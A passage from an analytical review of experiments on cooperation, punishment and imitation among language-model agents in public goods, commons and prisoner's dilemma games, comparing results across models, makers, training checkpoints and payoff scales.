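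The models adjusted their payments to what others paid. In games with scripted partners who paid a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' payments, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Some habits were still very rigid. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed its payment. Its groups reached the target in 2% of games.

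Huynh and colleagues did not let players punish one another, so their results can't show how these models would react to fines. But the results make small model size a less convincing explanation for the failures in SILICA and Teo's groups, because newer and larger models can also identify the choice with the higher payoff and act as if it made no difference. If these models react mainly to what they can see their partners do, a fine may work only if the history clearly shows what it was for.

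The closest test of fines with larger models is *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), which put Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x22B in the same group for ten rounds with punishment. When the agents could send one another one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens.

Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower earnings to exploitation and punishment. But exploitation only shifts tokens between players, and higher contributions make the group richer, so average earnings can have fallen only because the agents destroyed more tokens through punishment. They may have punished more because a promise to cooperate makes a low contribution look worse. When the multiplier was 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and slightly raised earnings.

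All these groups could punish, so the experiment doesn't show whether fines raised contributions. Fines can do so with some language models. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model trained on collective rewards contributed 94% to 97% with a punishment stage, but without one its contributions fell to 31% at one point in training.

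## Agents that copy successful strategies, with punishers among them

In a fixed group, an agent that loses tokens to fines has to work out for itself that contributing more would prevent them, and most of the models Bin Tareaf and Teo tested showed no sign of doing so. Punishment can also work through imitation. If fines make free-riders poor and agents copy whoever is doing well, free-riding can die out even if no free-rider learns why it lost tokens. But punishing also costs tokens, so agents that copy success may stop punishing.

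### Boyd and Richerson's model

In 1992, Boyd and Richerson worked out the conditions under which this process keeps punishers in a population. Sripada describes their game in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*. A group plays many rounds together. In each round, every player first cooperates or free-rides. Then every player can punish any other, which lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the target's by p. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time.

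Four strategies matter here. A punisher always cooperates and punishes free-riders. An easy-going cooperator always cooperates but never punishes, which makes it a second-order free-rider. A reluctant cooperator free-rides until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on. A moralist cooperates and punishes free-riders, players who do not punish free-riders, and players who do not punish those non-punishers.

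The table shows what each player using these strategies earns over ten rounds of the public goods game, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Players contribute everything or nothing, and each fine costs the punisher 5 tokens and takes 15 from the player fined. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Boyd and Richerson.

| Group | Punisher or moralist | Easy-going | Reluctant |
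|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reluctant | – | – | 200 |
| 1 punisher, 3 reluctant | 281 | – | 301 |
| 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 1 reluctant | 307 | 312 | 302 |
| 3 easy-going, 1 reluctant | – | 240 | 440 |
| 2 moralists, 1 easy-going, 1 reluctant | 302 | 282 | 302 |

When nearly everyone starts as a reluctant cooperator, most groups have no punisher, so nobody in them contributes and each player earns 200 tokens over the ten rounds. A lone punisher earns −7 tokens in the first round because it contributes and fines three free-riders. Its partners then contribute for the other nine rounds, and it finishes with 281. Punishers can therefore spread from small numbers if groups stay together long enough.

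Once punishers are common, easy-going cooperators earn slightly more than punishers (312 against 307), because they don't pay to fine others. As easy-going cooperators spread, more groups have no punisher, and in those groups a reluctant cooperator earns 440 by free-riding in every round. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) describe how the population in Boyd and Richerson's model settles into a mixture of all three strategies, probably with a good deal of cooperation, since punishers have pushed many of the reluctant cooperators into contributing.

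Punishment and cooperation evolve less easily in large groups. Every punisher fines every free-rider, although one fine would be enough to change a free-rider's behaviour, so the waste grows with group size. Krasnow and colleagues found that both still evolved in sizeable groups in simulations where agents could punish some free-riders some of the time and moved between groups.

### Why punishment can stabilise any norm

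Moralists remove the advantage of leaving punishment to others. In the last row of the table, both moralists fine the easy-going player for not punishing the free-rider, and that player finishes 20 tokens behind them. A population of moralists can keep out free-riders and second-order free-riders even in a very large group, as long as somebody occasionally makes a mistake that should be punished, because this reveals which players don't punish.

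Nothing in this argument requires the norm to be a good one. If obeying a rule costs a player c, and the n − 1 other members would all punish a violation, then obeying is worthwhile when

(n − 1) × p > c

The benefit to the group is not part of this condition. Suppose four moralists have a rule that everyone must destroy 12 of their 20 tokens each round. A player who refuses saves 12 tokens but loses 45 to fines from the other three, so everyone obeys and keeps 8 tokens instead of 20. Players who decline to fine a refuser are fined too. Sripada uses the same reasoning to explain how societies can maintain such different moral rules, including food taboos that have nothing to do with cooperation. A custom of punishing high contributors could presumably persist in the same way.

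The weak point is the assumption that people punish those who fail to punish. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) doubt that people also punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on, and they compare the infinite version to "a mathematical trick". They propose that people copy the majority as well as the successful. If people put weight α on copying the majority and 1 − α on copying whoever earns most, cooperation without punishment survives only when α is above one half. They consider this implausibly high because no useful new practice could then spread.

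Punishment needs far less help. If cooperation and punishment are already common, and cooperators fail to contribute by mistake with a small probability e, punishing survives when α is above roughly

e × k / p

If agents make mistakes 5% of the time and each fine takes away three times what it costs the punisher, the figure is about 1.7%. It is this low because punishers pay only for occasional mistakes. Punishing had become similarly cheap by the end of Gürerk's experiment.

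### The same strategies with language-model agents

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues rebuilt this model in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (April 2025), using agents that run on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that is now old. In their game, the diner's dilemma, four agents agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a budget meal or a premium one. An agent that orders the premium meal pays only a quarter of the extra cost, so ordering it counts as free-riding.

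Eight agents lived in a small simulated town and ate in two groups of four, one at a pub and one at a café. Each agent's prompt described one of Boyd and Richerson's four strategies in plain English. Each agent also had a lifestyle, such as going for hard morning runs and needing nutritious food. After ordering, the agents decided whom to scold, and moralists then decided whom to scold for not scolding. The researchers used the model again to update each agent's payoff.

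The agents did not choose whether to change strategy. The program picked a random role model for each agent, from either group, and applied a formula:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)))

With β set to 1, as in these runs, an agent has a 73% chance of copying a role model whose payoff is 1 point higher than its own, and a 95% chance if the gap is 3 points. If their payoffs are equal, the chance is 50%.

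Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes, each with two punishers and one easy-going cooperator. The first also had three moralists and two reluctant cooperators, and the second had two moralists and three reluctant cooperators. They ran each mix once at each of three levels of punishment, with ten dinners per run. Under the values they set, an agent lost 1 point for scolding another.

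| Loss to the punished agent | Started with 3 moralists, 2 reluctant | Started with 2 moralists, 3 reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second dinner | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 points | Punishers and moralists remained | Only moralists remained |
| 6 points | Only moralists remained | Punishers and moralists remained |

Reluctant cooperators won both runs without stated values and lost all four runs with stated values. This agrees with the theory, but the difference between a fine of 3 and a fine of 6 is not informative. The larger fine led to moralists alone in one mix and to a blend in the other. Once free-riders and non-punishers are gone, punishers and moralists behave identically and earn the same, so agents switch between the two strategies at random. With only eight agents, one strategy can easily disappear by chance.

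The results also measure how many agents use each strategy, not how many order the budget meal. A reluctant cooperator always orders the budget meal once another agent has scolded it, so a society of reluctant cooperators could in principle all be ordering it, though no agent would be left to discipline a new free-rider.

### How much the language model decided

Llama always ordered the meal its assigned strategy required, and almost always punished the agents it was supposed to punish. The lifestyles made no noticeable difference. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues take this as evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the evolution of cooperation in Boyd and Richerson's model. The agents can, but mostly because the prompts contained the strategies and a formula did the copying. A short program with the same rules would have produced much the same society and could have run thousands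 of times, whereas each run with Llama took about two and a half hours.

Llama had real influence only when the prompts gave no values for punishment. It then had to set how much a scolding took from the target and from the scolder, and cooperation did not prevail either time. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that Llama set the target's loss too low to offset the benefit of a premium meal. They don't report the values it used, so it may instead have set the scolder's loss too high or left scolding out of some payoffs.

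The list of strategies also favors cooperation. No agent could free-ride permanently, punish high contributors or respond to punishment by leaving. Heavy fines drove an o1-mini agent out of the sanctioning institution, but free-riders here are defined to always cooperate after a single scolding. To learn what Llama itself does, researchers could keep the dinners and payoffs but let agents write their own strategies, then decide in words whether to adopt another agent's.

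### A lake with unknown payoffs

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves more decisions to its agents. It came out in October 2025 and appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2026. The agents are villagers who fish in the same lake. The lake is a common-pool resource, meaning that everyone can use it, but whatever one person takes is gone for the others.

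The study builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues. According to Gupta and colleagues, its agents took from a common resource, talked and reflected on what had happened. They cooperated better when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone overfished. Gupta and colleagues wanted a stricter test, because a model may have learned from its training data how to behave in a game whose payoffs it can read. Their villagers are told only that they must eat a certain amount each day and will die if their savings fall below zero. They must infer the rest from their own results and everyone else's.

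Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish. If R fish are left after the catch, the lake grows back to

R + r × R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. With the study's listed capacity of 300 fish, the most that ten villagers can take sustainably is 15 fish a round in the harsh setting (r = 0.2) and 45 in the rich one (r = 0.6), or 1.5 and 4.5 each.

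After fishing, each villager can pay to fine one other villager. Each villager then rewrites its own strategy and proposes a community rule, and they all vote on the proposals. The winning rule goes into everyone's prompts for the next round. The villagers start with short mottos, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant").

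A run ends when the lake collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds, whichever comes first. A run can therefore be short because the villagers took too much from the lake or too little.

### Which villages lasted

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. They ran each combination of model, lake and starting mix ten times. In the harsh lake, villages running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Villages running on the smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their mottos. The only statistically significant difference between individual models was between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

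The models differed more clearly in the rich lake. DeepSeek-R1 outlasted the others and often reached the 50-round limit, especially when its villagers started out selfish. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o averaged around 30 rounds whatever the starting mottos. The smaller models often did better with a selfish start, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little to eat. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival in the rich lake, and the starting mix explained 2%.

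DeepSeek-R1 succeeded even though it never contributed to the public pool in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. A villager that empties the lake starves along with everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to limit its catch.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the shorter survival of GPT-4o and Claude to caution, since their catches levelled off at a lower share of the sustainable maximum. But a low catch can also mean that few fish are left, and the example rules they print for the rich lake suggest this explanation for GPT-4o. Both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began with a community rule of full effort. DeepSeek-R1's village had cut it to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's village still allowed 0.9 in round 10 and 0.8 in round 20, and reached 0.6 only by round 30. GPT-4o's problem in this example looks more like cutting effort too slowly than fishing too cautiously, although a few printed rules can't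 show whether the same is true of the other runs.

### What punishment, imitation and voting each contributed

Gupta and colleagues used simple rule-based agents, not language models, to check their design against findings from research on people, such as the decline of cooperation once punishment stops. They looked for effects in the same direction but did not compare numbers.

The rule-based agents copy strategies using a formula like the one in the diner's dilemma. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner. Stronger fines generally helped villages last longer at moderate growth rates. Altruistic groups did best in a harsh lake, and mixed groups did best in a rich one.

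Two details limit what these checks show about costly punishment. The study's parameter list sets the cost of punishing at zero, so the rule-based agents gained nothing from second-order free-riding. In the same list, selfish agents punish 40% to 50% of the violations they find and altruists punish at most 10%, although the accompanying text says altruists punish more. The selfish groups may therefore have been both greedier and stricter about punishing violations.

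The researchers never ran the language models without punishment, so nobody can tell from this study whether fines helped. Fines could even have shortened some runs, because a run ends when any villager's savings fall below zero. A fine of 10, the standard value in the rule-based runs, is more than two rounds of the largest sustainable catch in the rich lake. The printed prompts mention each villager's effort and total payoff but not who fined whom, so an agent may have had little chance to connect a loss with its cause, as in Teo's groups.

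The effects of imitation and voting are easier to assess, because Gupta and colleagues removed each of them in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. In these runs, a villager sees how others are doing and may change its own strategy, but unlike the rule-based agents, it has no formula that makes it copy anyone.

| Average rounds survived | No learning from others' results | Learning from others' results |
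|---|---|---|
| No community rule | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Community rule chosen by vote | 27.1 | 23.0 |

Gupta and colleagues report three of these averages. The fourth, 23.0 for the complete version, follows from their average of 20.98 across all four versions if each version had the same number of runs, as their statistical tests imply.

Voting added about 11 rounds when villagers could not learn from each other and about 5 when they could. Social learning added about 1 round without voting and subtracted about 4 with it. Given the scatter implied by the tests, a difference of 2 rounds between versions could easily be noise, so the benefit of voting is fairly secure, unlike that of social learning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that villagers sometimes imitated those who did best in the short term by overfishing.

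There was also a large difference between models that the averages don't show. With voting alone, GPT-4o's villages lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' villages lasted 32.3. An agreed rule seems to help only if the agents can come up with a good one in time.

### Copying during play and replacing agents afterwards

In the donor game, a strategy spreads when new agents replace the poorest half of a generation. In the diner's dilemma, strategies spread faster because agents change strategy while play continues. This faster spread can be bad for punishers.

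In the illustration of Boyd and Richerson's model, the lone punisher has −7 tokens after one round, while a player in a group without punishers has 20. The punisher is still behind after three rounds, with 57 tokens to 60, and moves ahead in the fourth. If agents compare earnings after every round, the punisher will probably give up its strategy before then. If they compare after ten rounds, it has 281 tokens to the other player's 200, and others copy it. The agents in the diner's dilemma could switch after every dinner, so punishment had to be strong enough to work almost at once.

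Whether punishment spreads depends as much on whom agents compare themselves with as on when they do so. The lone punisher earns more than players in groups without a punisher but finishes 20 tokens behind its own partners, who benefit from the fines without paying to impose them. Copying across groups can therefore spread punishment where copying within a group would eliminate it. The donor game ranks agents only within a single group. An agent that paid to make everyone more generous would rank below those who benefited and paid nothing, so costly punishment has little chance to spread there.

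The two routes also differ in how accurately they pass a strategy on. The formula in the diner's dilemma copies a strategy exactly, so rewriting can't introduce a bias. In the lake, every villager can rewrite its own strategy in every round, up to 50 times, compared with nine handovers in ten generations of the donor game. GPT-4o's move from full effort to 0.6 could be a response to falling catches, imitation of villagers who were doing well, or a tendency to make rules more moderate with each rewrite. Shuffling the payoffs that villagers see would show whether imitation played a part, and the same check would suit the donor game.

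## How training, maker and model version change cooperation

Villages running on DeepSeek-R1 outlasted the others in the rich lake, but the experiment couldn't show why because the models differed in several ways at once. A November 2026 report tested a single model at successive points in its training, which comes closer to identifying a cause. Other studies cover many models from several makers but provide weaker evidence about causes.

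### One model at ten points in its training

*Avalon-M1* describes a model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams. The researchers started from a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, trained it to imitate about 38,000 examples, and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to make highly rewarded behavior more likely.

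Teams made most of the attempts. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight more copies as specialists. They shared files and a message board while working on tasks such as rebuilding software in another programming language. Teams lost points if they hired fewer specialists than the rules allowed.

The program added up what a team's members earned and compared the total with other attempts at the same task, 16 in all. Training then made everything the members had written more likely if the team beat the average and less likely if it fell short, including the output of a specialist who had contributed nothing.

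A reward like this gives an agent no reason to free-ride. In a public goods game, an agent that aimed only to maximize the group's total would contribute everything. If this training carried over to other games, contributions should have risen as training continued.

Without punishment, the model's contributions rose at first, from 49% of its tokens at training step 50 to 81% at step 100. They then fell to 31% at step 150, stayed between 31% and 47% until step 180, and ended at 51% at step 200. Agents opened generously at every stage of training, but from step 150 on, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100.

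Comparing only steps 50 and 100 would suggest that this training makes a model much more generous. Comparing steps 50 and 150 would suggest the opposite, and comparing steps 50 and 200 would suggest no effect. Comparisons between two releases of a commercial model have the same problem, because they also cover only two points in the model's development.

With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. At step 150, adding the stage raised them by more than 60 percentage points. In SILICA and in Teo's groups, by contrast, contributions tended to fall when agents could punish. *Avalon-M1* reports what the agents contributed but not how often they punished or what they earned, so it is unclear whether the fines or the threat alone raised contributions, and whether the groups ended up richer.

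### Caution instead of greed

The researchers tracked the agents' stated reasons most closely in a stag hunt. Each of eight agents chooses between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six of them do so, and hunting a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. A free-rider gains nothing, because an agent that expects enough others to hunt the stag does best by joining them.

The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Groups succeeded in an average of 2.97 of three rounds at the start and 1.47 at the end. The share of agents mentioning the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 on. Openly self-interested reasons did not become more common (30% at step 50 and 18% to 25% near the end). Each agent's reasoning also grew from about 700 words to about 1,100.

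If the stated reasons are accurate, the agents had come to trust one another less rather than become greedier. This would also explain why the punishment stage had such a large effect in the public goods game. An agent that gives little because it doubts the others will contribute has less reason to do so when they all face fines for giving little.

A game between two teams gave a similar result. The share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% by step 150, then rose to 10–12% near the end. The agents kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both teams.

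During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate on a shared task rose from 10% to almost 60%, but this did not make the model contribute steadily to a public pool in the games.

These checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) are stronger evidence about training than a comparison between companies. Claude and GPT could cooperate differently because of their base models, sizes, makers or the text they first learned from. The checkpoints share all of these, so none of them can explain why contributions rose and fell.

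But this was a single training run, and a second one might peak at a different step or not at all. During the run, the time limit for each task also rose from two hours to just over five, and the researchers added new tasks. They did not train a matching model on the same tasks alone, so they can't separate the effect of the shared reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Testing began at step 50, so the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is unknown.

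### Twenty-five models from seven makers

Affonso's comparison from April 2026 covers 25 models and 826,990 decisions, but the models differ in many ways at once. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and simple programs with fixed strategies, such as always defecting. The nine larger models played only the programs, usually playing each game once against each program.

The models behaved much alike in games about coordination, competition and strategic thinking, but differed much more in how often they cooperated. For example, they did similarly well at guessing two thirds of the average guess, a game where each player has to work out how far ahead the others are thinking. The standard deviation divided by the mean, a standard measure of relative spread, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic thinking. For cooperation, the published rates give about 0.5.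 Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5%, and GPT-5 Nano least, at 1.5%.

The next table shows how cooperation changed between versions. Each row compares models that faced the same kinds of partners.

| Line of models | Cooperation, from older to newer (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0 (4.5), 70.9 (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 70.4 (4.5), 71.5 (4.6) |
| GPT Mini | 50.3 (4o), 38.5 (4.1), 6.3 (5) |
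| GPT Nano | 15.1 (4.1), 1.5 (5) |
| GPT, full size | 53.7 (4.1), 23.0 (5.3), 48.4 (5.4) |
| Gemini Flash | 8.3 (2.0), 28.5 (2.5), 56.8 (3) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2 (3), 35.7 (3.1) |

Affonso's conclusion that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's holds for the small models, but the large models changed in the opposite direction in their latest versions. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. The headline 33-fold drop at OpenAI also compares a Mini model with a Nano model. Between Mini models, the drop is eightfold, which is still large enough to matter to anyone who upgrades an agent and expects the same behavior.

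Average cooperation seems steady across versions of Anthropic's larger models, though the table covers only one change of version for each. The averages don't show a change in the tenth and last round, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 58.9%.

Affonso calls the maker the strongest predictor of cooperation. In the published rates, the maker accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but with 25 models and only seven makers, labels assigned at random would account for 25% on average. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's four large models. The rates for OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing that OpenAI made a model is little help in predicting how it will play.

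### Strategies written to order

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into computer code. The strategies played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. In this May 2026 evolutionary study, 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt leaned towards cooperation.

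The study then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At each step the program copied an agent, favouring those with higher payoffs, and the copy replaced another agent. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. In half of the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

Each model received three prompts. One asked for a strategy directly, one disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticize and rewrite its first answer. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when eight of the 12 agents started with it and moves never went wrong. If attitude made no difference to earnings, the aggressive attitude would take over 67% of the time. The figures for the two older models come from a 2025 study by Richard Willis and colleagues that used the same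 method.

| Model | Direct request (%) | Disguised as a story (%) | Criticized and rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 35 | 49 |

In every case, aggression took over in fewer than 67% of runs, so cooperative and neutral strategies generally earned more than aggressive ones. This advantage disappeared when moves frequently went wrong, and aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs with the four newer models.

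Zúñiga Bolívar finds that the outcome correlates most strongly with the model's maker, but warns that the maker may not be the cause. In the table, the prompt matters at least as much as the maker. Changing the prompt moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by 47 percentage points, while the four newer models differed by at most 34 points on any one prompt. Google's two models also differed. With a direct request and equal numbers of each attitude at the start, aggression took over with Gemini 2.5 Flash 2% of the time and with Gemini 3.1 Pro 14% of the time.

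The results show whether a model's cooperative strategies earn more than its aggressive ones, rather than how willing the model is to cooperate, because the prompt told it which attitude to write for. GPT-5.4 Mini looks very cooperative partly because it wrote poor aggressive strategies, which earned only 45% as much as its cooperative ones when the prompt asked for them directly. This may be why an OpenAI model looks cooperative here even though GPT-4o did badly in the donor game and GPT-5 Mini hardly cooperated in Affonso's games.

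### The same game in different units

All these rankings assume that a model's cooperation rate doesn't depend on trivial details of the game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested one such detail, the size of the payoffs. They posted the study in January 2026, and the journal *Interface Focus* later accepted a revised version with five models.

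The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling doesn't change which choice leads to the smaller penalty, so a player who cares only about penalties should behave the same way at every scale.

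They ran 10,000 games in five languages, with each model playing against itself. Each agent read one sentence that described it as cooperative or selfish. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when the sentence said "cooperative". A negative number means the agents described as selfish cooperated more.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales (%) | Effect of "cooperative", multiplier of 0.1 or less | Effect of "cooperative", larger multipliers |
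|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 and 45.2 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 and 68.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 and 87.2 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 and 49.4 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 and 91.0 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the scale. Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of any model, at different scales. Most of the large changes came at small scales, where the penalties were fractions. Cooperation often rose in some models while it fell in others, so an average over all five would hide much of the effect.

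Han and colleagues changed only the scale of the payoffs, so the change in numbers caused the change in cooperation, but they could not establish how. Models may process fractions differently because fractions are rarer in their training text. Parts of the prompt that don't scale, such as the story and the personality, may matter more when the numbers are small. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people react to higher stakes, or their makers' later training may have shaped the response.

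The personality results also raise doubt about what these games measure. Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time when described as cooperative and 79.8% when described as selfish. The prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the authorities. If so, a low score partly reflects how a model interpreted the scenario.

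The effect of scale also varied by language and was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the agents to maximize a reward, which may explain the differences between languages.

### What could cause the differences

All these models first learned from enormous amounts of human text, including textbooks and accounts of experiments. Affonso suggests that models agree in competitive games because they learned from shared mathematical and logical material. Shared material can't easily explain why they differ so much in cooperation, unless the texts differed in ways that makers have not disclosed. None of these studies changed the training text and measured the result, so the evidence about its effect is circumstantial.

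Makers then train models to be helpful, usually by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Affonso credits Anthropic's version of this training for the high cooperation of its larger models. As evidence, Affonso notes that Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. But the words and the choices both come from the finished model, so we can't tell from them which stage of training produced either. OpenAI also trains its models to be helpful, yet its GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Comparing copies of one model from before and after this stage would test whether the training causes cooperation.

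The Avalon checkpoints provide that kind of comparison for reinforcement learning on tasks. They are good evidence that such training can greatly increase or decrease cooperation, but they can't show whether rewarding agents as a team makes them more or less cooperative than rewarding them individually.

According to *Avalon-M1*, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 describes teams of up to 100 agents, whose scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. Members of a team share one goal, so the scores measure how well they coordinate, not whether they would contribute if they could gain by free-riding.

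The evidence on reasoning effort is more clearly causal, because researchers can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The effect ranged from almost nothing in Claude Haiku 4.5 to a complete collapse of cooperation in Qwen3-30B's one-shot games. When Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts had models criticize and rewrite their strategies, aggressive strategies earned more relative to cooperative ones in all four newer models. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies went from earning 61% as much as cooperative ones to 91%. More reasoning can therefore make a model better at playing aggressively when the prompt asks for aggression, which is different from making it more likely to defect without such a prompt.

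Model size has no consistent effect. Contributions did not rise or fall steadily across the six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5 Nano, but the two models in each pair may also differ in training.

Different partners may explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%), which weakens the gap as evidence for an effect of size. After the first round, Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's 50% of the time. Both models mostly returned cooperation and punished defection. If Haiku had faced the same mix of partners' moves as Opus and responded as it usually did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68% of them, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This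 adjustment may correct too much, because some of the programs cooperate only with players who cooperate, so Opus's own cooperation was partly why its partners cooperated more.
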